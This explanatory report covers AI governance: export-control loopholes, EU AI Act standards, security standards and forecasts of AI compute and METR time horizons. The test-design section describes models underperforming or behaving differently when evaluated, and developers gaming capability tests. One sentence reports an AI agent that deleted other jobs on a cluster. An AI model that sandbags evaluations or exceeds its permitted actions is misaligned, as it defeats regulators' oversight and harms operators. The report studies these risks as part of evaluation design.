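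Stronger security may burden AI companies more by slowing them down than by its expense. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wants the companies to adopt measures similar to those in RAND's upper levels, which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more "and should frankly be required to". Both are former national security officials, who might be expected to favour more security and more government involvement. But Anthropic's own policy supports their point, since the company recommends SL4 for the whole industry but declines to promise that it will meet that level alone.

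The companies' choices give a rough idea of where an extra specialist would help. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May 15 to September 30 to use the same resources for more basic improvements. This is what one would expect if commercial pressure leads companies to fund ordinary security first. It also suggests that Anthropic lacked the skilled labour, or at least the management attention, to do both at once. Another engineer might have let the company do both sooner, but it might also have assigned that engineer to a new product.

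There are many security firms outside the AI companies, but 80,000 Hours finds that very few of them work on defending AI systems against states. Someone who does this work is less likely to duplicate what would have happened anyway, but 80,000 Hours also warns that what they build may get little use. Nobody has measured either effect. A specialist who joins a large company's security team will probably do work that the company would otherwise have paid somebody else to do, while one who joins a small group designing defences for SL5 will do work that no company has yet agreed to adopt.

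## Case studies of technical standards and rules

A secure design or a good test affects most companies only after it becomes part of a rule they must obey or a standard they have reason to follow. The wording matters a lot because companies' engineers will study it as closely as the people who wrote it. The US chip rule of October 2022 is the clearest example because anyone can check its arithmetic.

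### The chip rule and its repair

The Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that reached both a processing limit and an interconnect limit. Officials measured processing by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. They set the limit for interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, at 600 gigabytes a second. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, which carries out 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and has links that run at 600 gigabytes a second.

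Since the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia needed to get under only one of them. The A800 had the A100's processing power, but its links were a third slower, at 400 gigabytes a second. 80,000 Hours notes that Nvidia had it on the market within months. Slower links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together, and engineers can recover some of the lost performance by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

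The interconnect limit did have the useful effect of exempting Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers that scores about 5,285 on processing but has far slower links. In October 2023 officials dropped that limit and restricted any chip that scored 4,800 or more, including the RTX 4090. They also restricted chips that scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92, where density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise a company could have replaced one A100 with two half-size chips, each scoring only 2,496 but with a density of about 6. A lower tier covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

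| Chip | Processing score | Density | Links (gigabytes a second) | Under the 2022 limits | Under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Free | Restricted |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 64 | Free | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Free | Free |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the redraft, and it scored 32 points below the lower tier's limit. The redrafted rule no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia could make the H20's links faster than the A100's. The rule also didn't limit memory speed, which often determines how fast a chip can run a trained language model. The H20's memory was about twice as fast as the A100's. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20.

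The redraft still had some effect, because the H20 had less than half of the A100's processing power, while the A800 had all of it. An engineer looking for the simplest way to get a chip under the 2022 limits could have found the A800 in an afternoon. But the published rule doesn't show whether anybody warned the department about this, so outsiders can't tell whether it lacked the expertise or knowingly took the risk.

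### How a European standard gains legal force

The Commerce Department could rewrite its rule in a year because it acts on its own authority. A harmonised standard in the European Union involves many more parties. The European Commission described most of the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

| Step | Who acts | What a technical contributor can do |
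|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that cover named legal duties | Advise on which duties anyone can yet measure |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group write the text | Bring definitions, test methods and ready wording |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies vote and send comments; any stakeholder may comment | Try the draft on a real system and propose better wording |
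| Formal vote | National standards bodies accept or reject the final text | Advise the national committee |
| Assessment | The Commission compares the standard with the law | As an official, check that two testers would get the same result |
| Citation | The Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins | Help companies apply it |
| Objection | Parliament or a member state objects, and the Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the listing | Supply evidence that compliant products still cause the harm |

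Engineers normally enter standards work by joining a national standards body, which charges a fee, and asking for a place in its delegation. Much of their influence comes from drafting. Kris Shrishak, who long represented the Irish Council for Civil Liberties in this work, told a campaign group that a draft often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions. Participants who already have a written policy can therefore shape how the draft approaches its subject.

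Commission officials attend the committee's meetings (seven did at the time of the reply), but they cannot vote and do not draft. The Commission's power comes at the end, when it can refuse to list a standard. It judges the text against a checklist, under which requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests must be reproducible. In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied this checklist to all the AI drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

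The Commission had also considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the AI Act's duty to run a quality management system. It decided against this because "risk" has a fundamentally different meaning in the standard than in the Act. A company could have followed the standard perfectly and still missed the purpose of the law. The European committee therefore needed a standard of its own.

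### One standard in three and a half years

That committee, JTC 21, was formed in 2021 and has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. In May 2023 the Commission asked it for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education, workplaces and critical infrastructure. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the committee missed its April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

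In October 2025 the two parent organisations, CEN and CENELEC, announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts to speed up the work (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the public enquiry on a draft went well, it would skip the formal vote, and the committee would address the comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

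The first result was EN 18286, the quality management standard, whose formal vote closed on June 11, 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on July 30, and it gained legal force on October 14, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). That was 41 months after the Commission's first request.

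Most of the remaining standards are late. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, Portail Qualité, lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 in development. The published ones include reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The drafts cover risk management, cybersecurity, bias, the quality of data sets, logging and human oversight, which involve most of the difficult measurement.

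Lawmakers then postponed the duties for most high-risk systems by 16 months, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the duties for AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028. The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the change, gives the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected.

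This is good evidence for Steinhardt's claim that missing technical work can delay governance. A parliament had already passed the law and companies had no agreed way to follow it, whereas in the nuclear test ban governments had adequate instruments for decades and did not use them. But the same preamble also attributes the problem to member states setting up their authorities late, and people who wanted a lighter law had their own reasons to welcome a delay. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels only gained time.

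More experts also wouldn't necessarily have made the committee faster. A group of 300 people who have to reach consensus may be slow because of its size, and CEN and CENELEC turned to a smaller group when they wanted speed.

### Who fills the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that Shrishak spoke to, identified 143 committee members from what they had written about themselves online (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The group put the corporate share of the French, British and Dutch national committees at 56%, 50% and 58% respectively (Euronews, 2025).

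A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries voice much the same opinion, then realising they all had the same line manager. Consultants do not have to say publicly who is paying them. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that global companies want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer descriptions of good practice to enforceable requirements.

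The European Commission (2025) accepted in January of that year that industry was in the majority, and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. A year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 survey of members in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The campaigners' count and the survey are both weak evidence. The campaigners identified fewer than half of the members, and people who advertise their committee work online may well be the ones whose employers profit from it. The survey relied on members' descriptions of themselves, and a consultant might tick "independent". Neither count measures influence, which depends heavily on how much time members can give. Civil-society groups and small firms lack the money and hours to take part fully, according to ITU's report.

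The Commission argues in its defence that companies have the expertise and will be the main users of the standards, and that it reviews everything before a standard gains legal force. Its refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 supports the last point, because it went against the companies that wanted European standards to match international ones. A small-business association also leads the working group drafting the standards on risk, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives the consumer group ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000 for standards work of all kinds, far less than one large technology company can spend.

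The European Ombudsman closed the case in November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission's review was meaningful, but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open. The decision concerns the Commission's conduct and does not settle whether the drafts favour industry.

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, raises a more basic objection that better representation would not settle. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that standards should never define ethical values or fundamental rights. How much bias a hiring system may show is a political decision, and an engineer on the committee has no more right to make it than anyone else. Engineers can say how to measure the bias and how large the measurement error is.

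### The Code of Practice

No harmonised standards exist for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It relies instead on a Code of Practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025 after about nine months of drafting, with comments from nearly a thousand participants.

The Code's chapter on safety and security takes the Act's duty to evaluate the most advanced models and reduce systemic risks, and splits it into steps that an official can check:

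- The provider writes a framework that defines levels of risk by what a model can do.
- It tests each model for specified risks, among them cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control.
- Its testers try to bring out the model's full abilities, with skill and resources that match those of likely misusers.
- It decides against its own written criteria whether the risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on the model.
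- It reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious security breach like the theft of model weights.

The Code gives officials more to inspect than a bare requirement to "assess systemic risk" would. An official can ask for a company's framework, find the risk level it set for cyberattacks, and check whether its tests could have detected a model that reached that level. The Code's weakness is that each company sets its own levels, so two companies with equally dangerous models could make different decisions while both following their own frameworks.

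Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* adds that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta did not sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that go far beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. By contrast, *Coded for Privileged Access*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues that large technology companies weakened the rules for advanced AI.

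The Act still binds Meta even though it refused to sign, and any provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. Providers that sign can still be fined, because only a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption of compliance.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code. In the year before enforcement began, according to the European Commission, the office collected information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. An official told Tech Policy Press that the office meant to keep up a "constructive dialogue". The quality of these talks depends on the government's engineers, and the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also calls for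 the office to have enough permanent staff with "in-depth competences and technical expertise".

### From a duty to a test

Suppose a regulator wants to replace the rule "test for dangerous cyber ability" with one that leaves less to the developer's discretion. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part | Requirement | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 60 unpublished break-ins on simulated company networks, held by an outside tester | Train the model to fail tasks that look like the test |
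| Elicitation | A version without safety training, with standard hacking tools and ten attempts at each task | Supply poor tools, or stop each attempt early |
| Pass mark | The model counts as dangerous if it solves 12 or more tasks, each in at least one attempt | Repeat the whole test and report the lowest score |
| Reporting | Every run goes to the regulator before release or wide internal use | Test an early version, then go on training |

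Developers usually want a high score on AI benchmarks, but here the developer wants a low one, so the easiest way to cheat is to make too little effort. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each task in one attempt, it will solve about 3 of the 60 tasks with a single attempt at each. With ten attempts, its chance of solving each task at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and it will solve about 24. The rule would class the same model as safe with one attempt per task and dangerous with ten, so a requirement that omits the number of attempts lets the developer determine the result.

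Chance can also let a dangerous model pass the test. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving each task within its ten attempts. It should solve about 15 tasks, which is above the mark of 12, but about 15% of the time it will solve fewer than 12 and count as safe. A developer who runs the whole test three times and reports only the lowest score has a 38% chance of reporting a score below 12. Lowering the mark to 9 cuts the chance that this model counts as safe in a single test to about 2%. But a weaker model, with a 10% chance of solving each task, will then count as dangerous about 14% of the time, up from less than 2%. Statisticians can describe this trade-off, but someone still has to decide which error is worse.

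Models may also behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. An outside tester can make this harder by building tasks that resemble ordinary work. The tester can also check whether a little extra training suddenly raises the score, which would suggest that the model had been performing below its actual ability.

The example is also relevant to the complaint that standards lag behind the technology. A committee that wrote the 60 tasks into the standard itself would need a new enquiry and vote whenever models became too capable for them. It can instead standardise the parts that go out of date slowly, such as how to count attempts and what to report, and name a body to replace the tasks every few months. The drawback is that this body gains a good deal of power, including the power to make the test easier when companies complain.

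### Security standards for American data centres

NIST staff draft a guidance document, invite comments and publish the final version, without a vote among national bodies. An outsider can influence a draft quickly, but the guidance is voluntary, so companies may not follow it.

Several groups have pressed NIST to write a security standard for AI data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, found that no such standard existed and recommended that NIST's computer security division write one with CAISI. The report proposed starting with current good practice and working up to defences against attacks by states. Governments could then require the standard in procurement or as a condition of exports, and companies could use it to satisfy insurers and customers.

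The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains leading models. It found that the standards were designed for other settings. For instance, ordinary defences inspect traffic entering or leaving a building, but in a training cluster huge volumes of data pass between chips, often too fast to inspect.

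Another gap concerns checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that engineers save during training so that they can restart after a fault. If engineers save one every six hours during a 139-day run, they make 556 copies. A security standard that protects only "the final model" would cover none of them, even though one late checkpoint would be enough for a thief.

Officials and companies met at a NIST workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026. The agenda lists a talk by Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI on a framework for a data centre security standard, and speakers from Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, HPE and Qualcomm, but it records no decisions. The SL5 Task Force presented its main overlay and a second one that adapts the rules US intelligence agencies use for secure rooms.

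The task force had published its first draft only in March, so a small outside group got a hearing from the responsible officials within four months, much faster than anything in JTC 21. The groups' influence on NIST is less clear. The Foundation for American Innovation recommended writing overlays on NIST's existing catalogue of controls, but noted that NIST was already using overlays for AI security, so the agency might have done the same without the advice.

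Timing also limits the value of this work. Companies are building data centres now, and even a perfect standard in 2029 would do little for one built in 2026.

### Paperwork

Shrishak's main worry about the European standards is that a company can follow them, comply with the law, and still cause harm. For example, a standard for representative data might list steps for finding and correcting bias, and a company could follow them all and still have a hiring system that discriminates. Hallensleben partly agrees, saying that standards bodies tend to focus on process rather than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

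EN 18286 fits the description, because it covers how a company manages quality and sets no limit on what its product may do. Its defenders reply that somebody can verify the processes, as CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* puts it. Records also help after something goes wrong. A requirement to keep logs would have helped Anthropic investigate the AI agent that deleted other jobs on its cluster.

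The reply works only if somebody reads the records. Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves, so a thorough file may go unread until a regulator asks for it. Outcome tests like the cyber example are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but they need a measurable outcome, and nobody has agreed on one for much of what the Act protects.

### What one expert changed

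Outsiders can rarely tell who was responsible for a particular clause. The European code of conduct forbids participants to name other attendees without their consent, and the Commission says it has no record of members' employers.

The best lead concerns EN 18286, the only AI Act standard with legal force so far. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one of its fellows, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor for that standard. StandICT.eu is an EU-funded scheme that supports experts who need money to take part in standards work. A convenor leads the discussion and steers a group towards agreement, so a funded expert had an influential role. The listing does not show which requirements Grafenauer changed, or whether someone else would have brought the group to agreement just as fast.

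A newcomer's affiliation seems to matter. In the campaigners' sample, one more member from civil society would have raised that group's number by 8%, while one more from a company or consultancy would have raised theirs by about 1%. But civil society would still have been outnumbered 78 to 14, so a newcomer who only attends and votes with the others changes little. One who brings a tested method and finished wording has a better chance of making a difference, since Shrishak's account suggests that the first usable text shapes what follows.

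Companies need the whole set of standards, so saving a month on the slowest draft could help everyone, while finishing an easier one a month early may not bring the law into effect any sooner. CEN and CENELEC gave their six late drafts to people who were already active in the committee. An engineer who joins today would probably have to do a lot of ordinary committee work before being chosen for such a group.

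## Measurements of AI progress and the forecasts drawn from them

Laws that apply only to the largest AI models depend on someone knowing how large those models are and how fast they are growing. Forecasters collect data on models, chips and test results, fit a trend and extend it. Institutions can use a forecast that gives a date and a range of error. For example, an official can plan staffing from a forecast that between 51 and 119 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2026. Good data are hard to get because AI companies publish little about their best models.

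### Estimating a training run from outside

If a developer publishes the number of weights and tokens, a forecaster can put them into the earlier formula. If it doesn't, the forecaster can start from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds,

where utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves in practice. The clues might come from a press release, an executive's remark or a satellite picture of a data centre. In an invented case, a company boasts of a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and releases a model some months after the cluster opens. If training took 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilisation, the total lies between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a wide range, but it settles whether the model exceeds 10²⁶. With 40,000 chips the range would be about 6 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and the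 forecaster could not tell.

When even the hardware is secret, a forecaster can estimate a model's training computation by comparing its test scores with those of models whose training computation is public. This works only if the developers use similar algorithms, so the estimate is too high for a model trained with a more efficient method.

The research group Epoch AI maintains a public database of such estimates. It held training figures for more than 450 models when *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) drew on it. The database lists only "notable" models, such as those with over 1,000 citations, a million monthly users or a training cost above $1 million, so it covers the largest models well and smaller ones poorly. New models appear in it some months late.

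According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. It lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At fivefold annual growth, a run about ten times larger would exist by December 2026, but outsiders could confirm it only if the developer revealed something about its size or hardware.

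The interval describes the past trend, and future growth could fall outside it. Part of the past growth came from training runs, whose length has increased by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense and expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027. If the other sources of growth continued unchanged, the total would then grow by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6, a year. Companies could make up the difference by buying more chips, but Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. They can't do so for long once they use most of the world's supply.

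### METR's time horizons

Training computation is an input, but regulators care more about what a model can do. METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out a particular type of file from a list of four names, took a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. For 21 tasks without usable human times, the researchers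 estimated the length themselves.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to its results:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where

- p is the chance that the model succeeds;
- t is the length of the task;
- h is the model's 50% time horizon;
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. For a model with a horizon of two hours and β of 0.86, the curve gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task, 80% on a 24-minute task and 23% on an eight-hour task. This model's 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

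They also found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Growth has since sped up. METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in its update of November 20, 2026, according to The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | When METR published the figure | 50% time horizon |
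|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | March 2025 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Small differences in the doubling time make a large difference to forecasts that extend the trend. Going from a 40-hour working week to a 167-hour working month takes about two doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon around mid-2027, but if each takes 207 days, they would reach it in early 2028. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues gave a central estimate of mid-2029 but noted that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 would bring it forward to about 2027.

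METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, warns against several misreadings. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such a model also can't replace two hours of an experienced employee's time, because METR's timings come from people who are new to each problem. On a sample of METR's own software work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, so two hours for a newcomer might be 7 to 24 minutes for someone who maintains the code.

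### Models that outgrow the tasks

A test suite measures a model well only if the model fails a fair number of the tasks. By January 2026 METR had enlarged its suite, but the suite still had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Horizon estimates are imprecise when a suite has few long tasks. Suppose a suite has only ten tasks of about 20 hours, and a model's true horizon is also 20 hours. The model would solve five of them on average, and between three and seven about 89% of the time. If the forecaster keeps β at 0.86, three successes imply a horizon of 7.5 hours and seven imply 53 hours. The real results were about as imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

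The choice of statistical method also matters more as models near the top of the task suite. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, the time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Forecasters can therefore trust the growth rate more than the latest horizon, but the date when models reach a given horizon depends on both.

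Even the rate of progress depends on how much harder tasks become with each doubling of the time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and count as equal progress when a straight line is fitted to the published horizons.

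METR addressed this by adding much longer tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used for the November update. Calibrating 50 week-long tasks by timing three people on each would take 6,000 hours, more than twice the total human time in the original study. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from the performance of AI models instead. This would take far less human time, but the predictions would no longer be an independent measurement of difficulty.

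Some abilities cannot be scored automatically. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its general index of ability.

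These results suggest that someone entering this career would add most by building and timing tasks that current models fail. Such tasks are slow and expensive to produce, and METR's readers have too few of them. Fitting one more curve to the same data would probably add little, since AI wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, and the reanalysis left the trend almost unchanged.

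### When models cross a legal line

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then carry out the evaluations and reporting described in the Code of Practice. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of leading models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The AI Act also requires developers to look ahead, because they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed its threshold.

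If a class of models now uses C FLOP and grows by a factor of g each year, it will use C × gᵗ after t years. Setting that equal to a threshold T and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(T/C) ÷ ln(g).

If a country's start-ups train their best models with 10²⁵ FLOP today, and that compute grows 4.5-fold a year, they will reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in ln(10) ÷ ln(4.5), or about 1.5 years. The table gives the time in months for other growth rates.

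| Growth per year (g) | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 4 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 4.5 | 18 months | 37 months |
| 5 | 17 months | 34 months |
| 6 | 15 months | 31 months |

Varying the growth rate g across Epoch AI's interval of four to six moves the date by less than five months for a tenfold gap and by about nine months for a hundredfold gap. An error in C, the compute used by today's models, can move it as much. If the start-ups really use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, they will reach the threshold one doubling time early, which is 5.2 months at fivefold growth. When a threshold is already close, a legislature may gain more from a better estimate of C than of g.

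### How many models a threshold covers

An enforcement agency also needs to know how many models it will have to supervise. To forecast this, Kumar and Manning projected the total computation available for AI, assumed that 40% of it (30% from 2027) would go to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of the training computation.

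The median forecast was that 165 models would be trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the median was 81, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. These counts differ from the number of models the EU AI Act will cover, because some models will never go on sale in Europe and companies that modify another company's model may acquire duties of their own.

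The growth rate in the first step was partly a matter of taste. One source suggested that total computation would grow by 3.4 times a year and another by 6.3, so Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight and got about 4.1. They also published the results for other weights:

| Growth in total AI computation per year | Models above 10²⁵ by end of 2028 | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
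|---|---|---|---|
| About 3.7 | 150 | 64 | 15 |
| About 4.1 | 165 | 81 | 27 |
| About 4.9 | 195 | 101 | 41 |

Raising the growth rate from 3.7 to 4.9 adds 30% to the number of models above the EU's threshold but nearly triples the number above 10²⁷. Many models will pass the lower threshold well before 2028 at either rate, but whether the largest models pass the higher one at all depends on the growth rate. A legislature that sets a high threshold to spare smaller companies therefore gets a much less certain forecast of its own workload.

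Other assumptions matter even more than growth. To allow for small models missing from the database, Kumar and Manning tried giving small models a larger share of the computation, and in the most extreme version the median at 10²⁵ rose to 359. When they tested their model, its 90% intervals contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023. But they had also used those years to build the model, so the test is weaker than a forecast of years not used to build it.

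They also considered a threshold that moves with the technology and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. The median forecast is then steady at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would give an agency a steady workload. But a model just under the threshold in 2028 could be far more capable than any the rule covered in 2025. If danger depends on a model's capabilities rather than its size relative to the largest model, the rule would exempt increasingly dangerous models each year.

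### Judgment and scenarios

A forecaster can't tell from a trend alone whether something new is about to break it. Judgment-based forecasters start from a trend or a historical frequency and adjust it for what else they know. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

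A forecast in this form shows readers which number came from data and which from opinion, and lets them replace the adjustment with their own. It is also easy to check, because METR will either publish a horizon above 40 hours or not. Organisations often combine several people's judgments. If three forecasters give an event probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%, the median is 20% and the mean is about 27%, so the organisation has to choose its method before it sees which answer it prefers.

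Scenario writers instead describe one possible future in detail, usually in chronological order. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, which follows AI companies as their models take over more and more of the work of AI research. Writing a scenario forces writers to make their numbers consistent. For instance, the computing forecast behind *AI 2027* multiplied yearly growth factors of 1.35 for the number of chips, 1.65 for their efficiency and 1.5 for the share that AI developers use. The product is about 3.4, and Kumar and Manning took their lower growth rate from it.

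A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong in some respect. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole scenario has an 11% chance. Vivid detail can make it seem more likely than that. Officials can still use a scenario to work out what they would want ready, such as a legal power or a measurement, if events went roughly that way. Scenarios are better for preparing for a possibility than for estimating its probability.

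### Whether computation still tracks risk

A compute threshold is based on the assumption that models trained with more computation are more dangerous. Better algorithms weaken this link by letting developers achieve the same ability with less computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for such improvements. If algorithms cut the computation needed for a dangerous ability by a factor of three each year (an invented rate), the crossing formula shows that an ability that first appears at 10²⁶ FLOP will be possible at 10²⁵ FLOP after ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or about two years. Distillation can lower the requirement further.

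A bigger gap in the law is that its thresholds count the computation used to train a model but not the computation used at run time, when reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's general index of ability has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 for non-reasoning models. Some of the difference comes from extra training, which does count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how the largest developers divide their computing between research, training and running models, which would help a regulator see how much computation the thresholds leave out.

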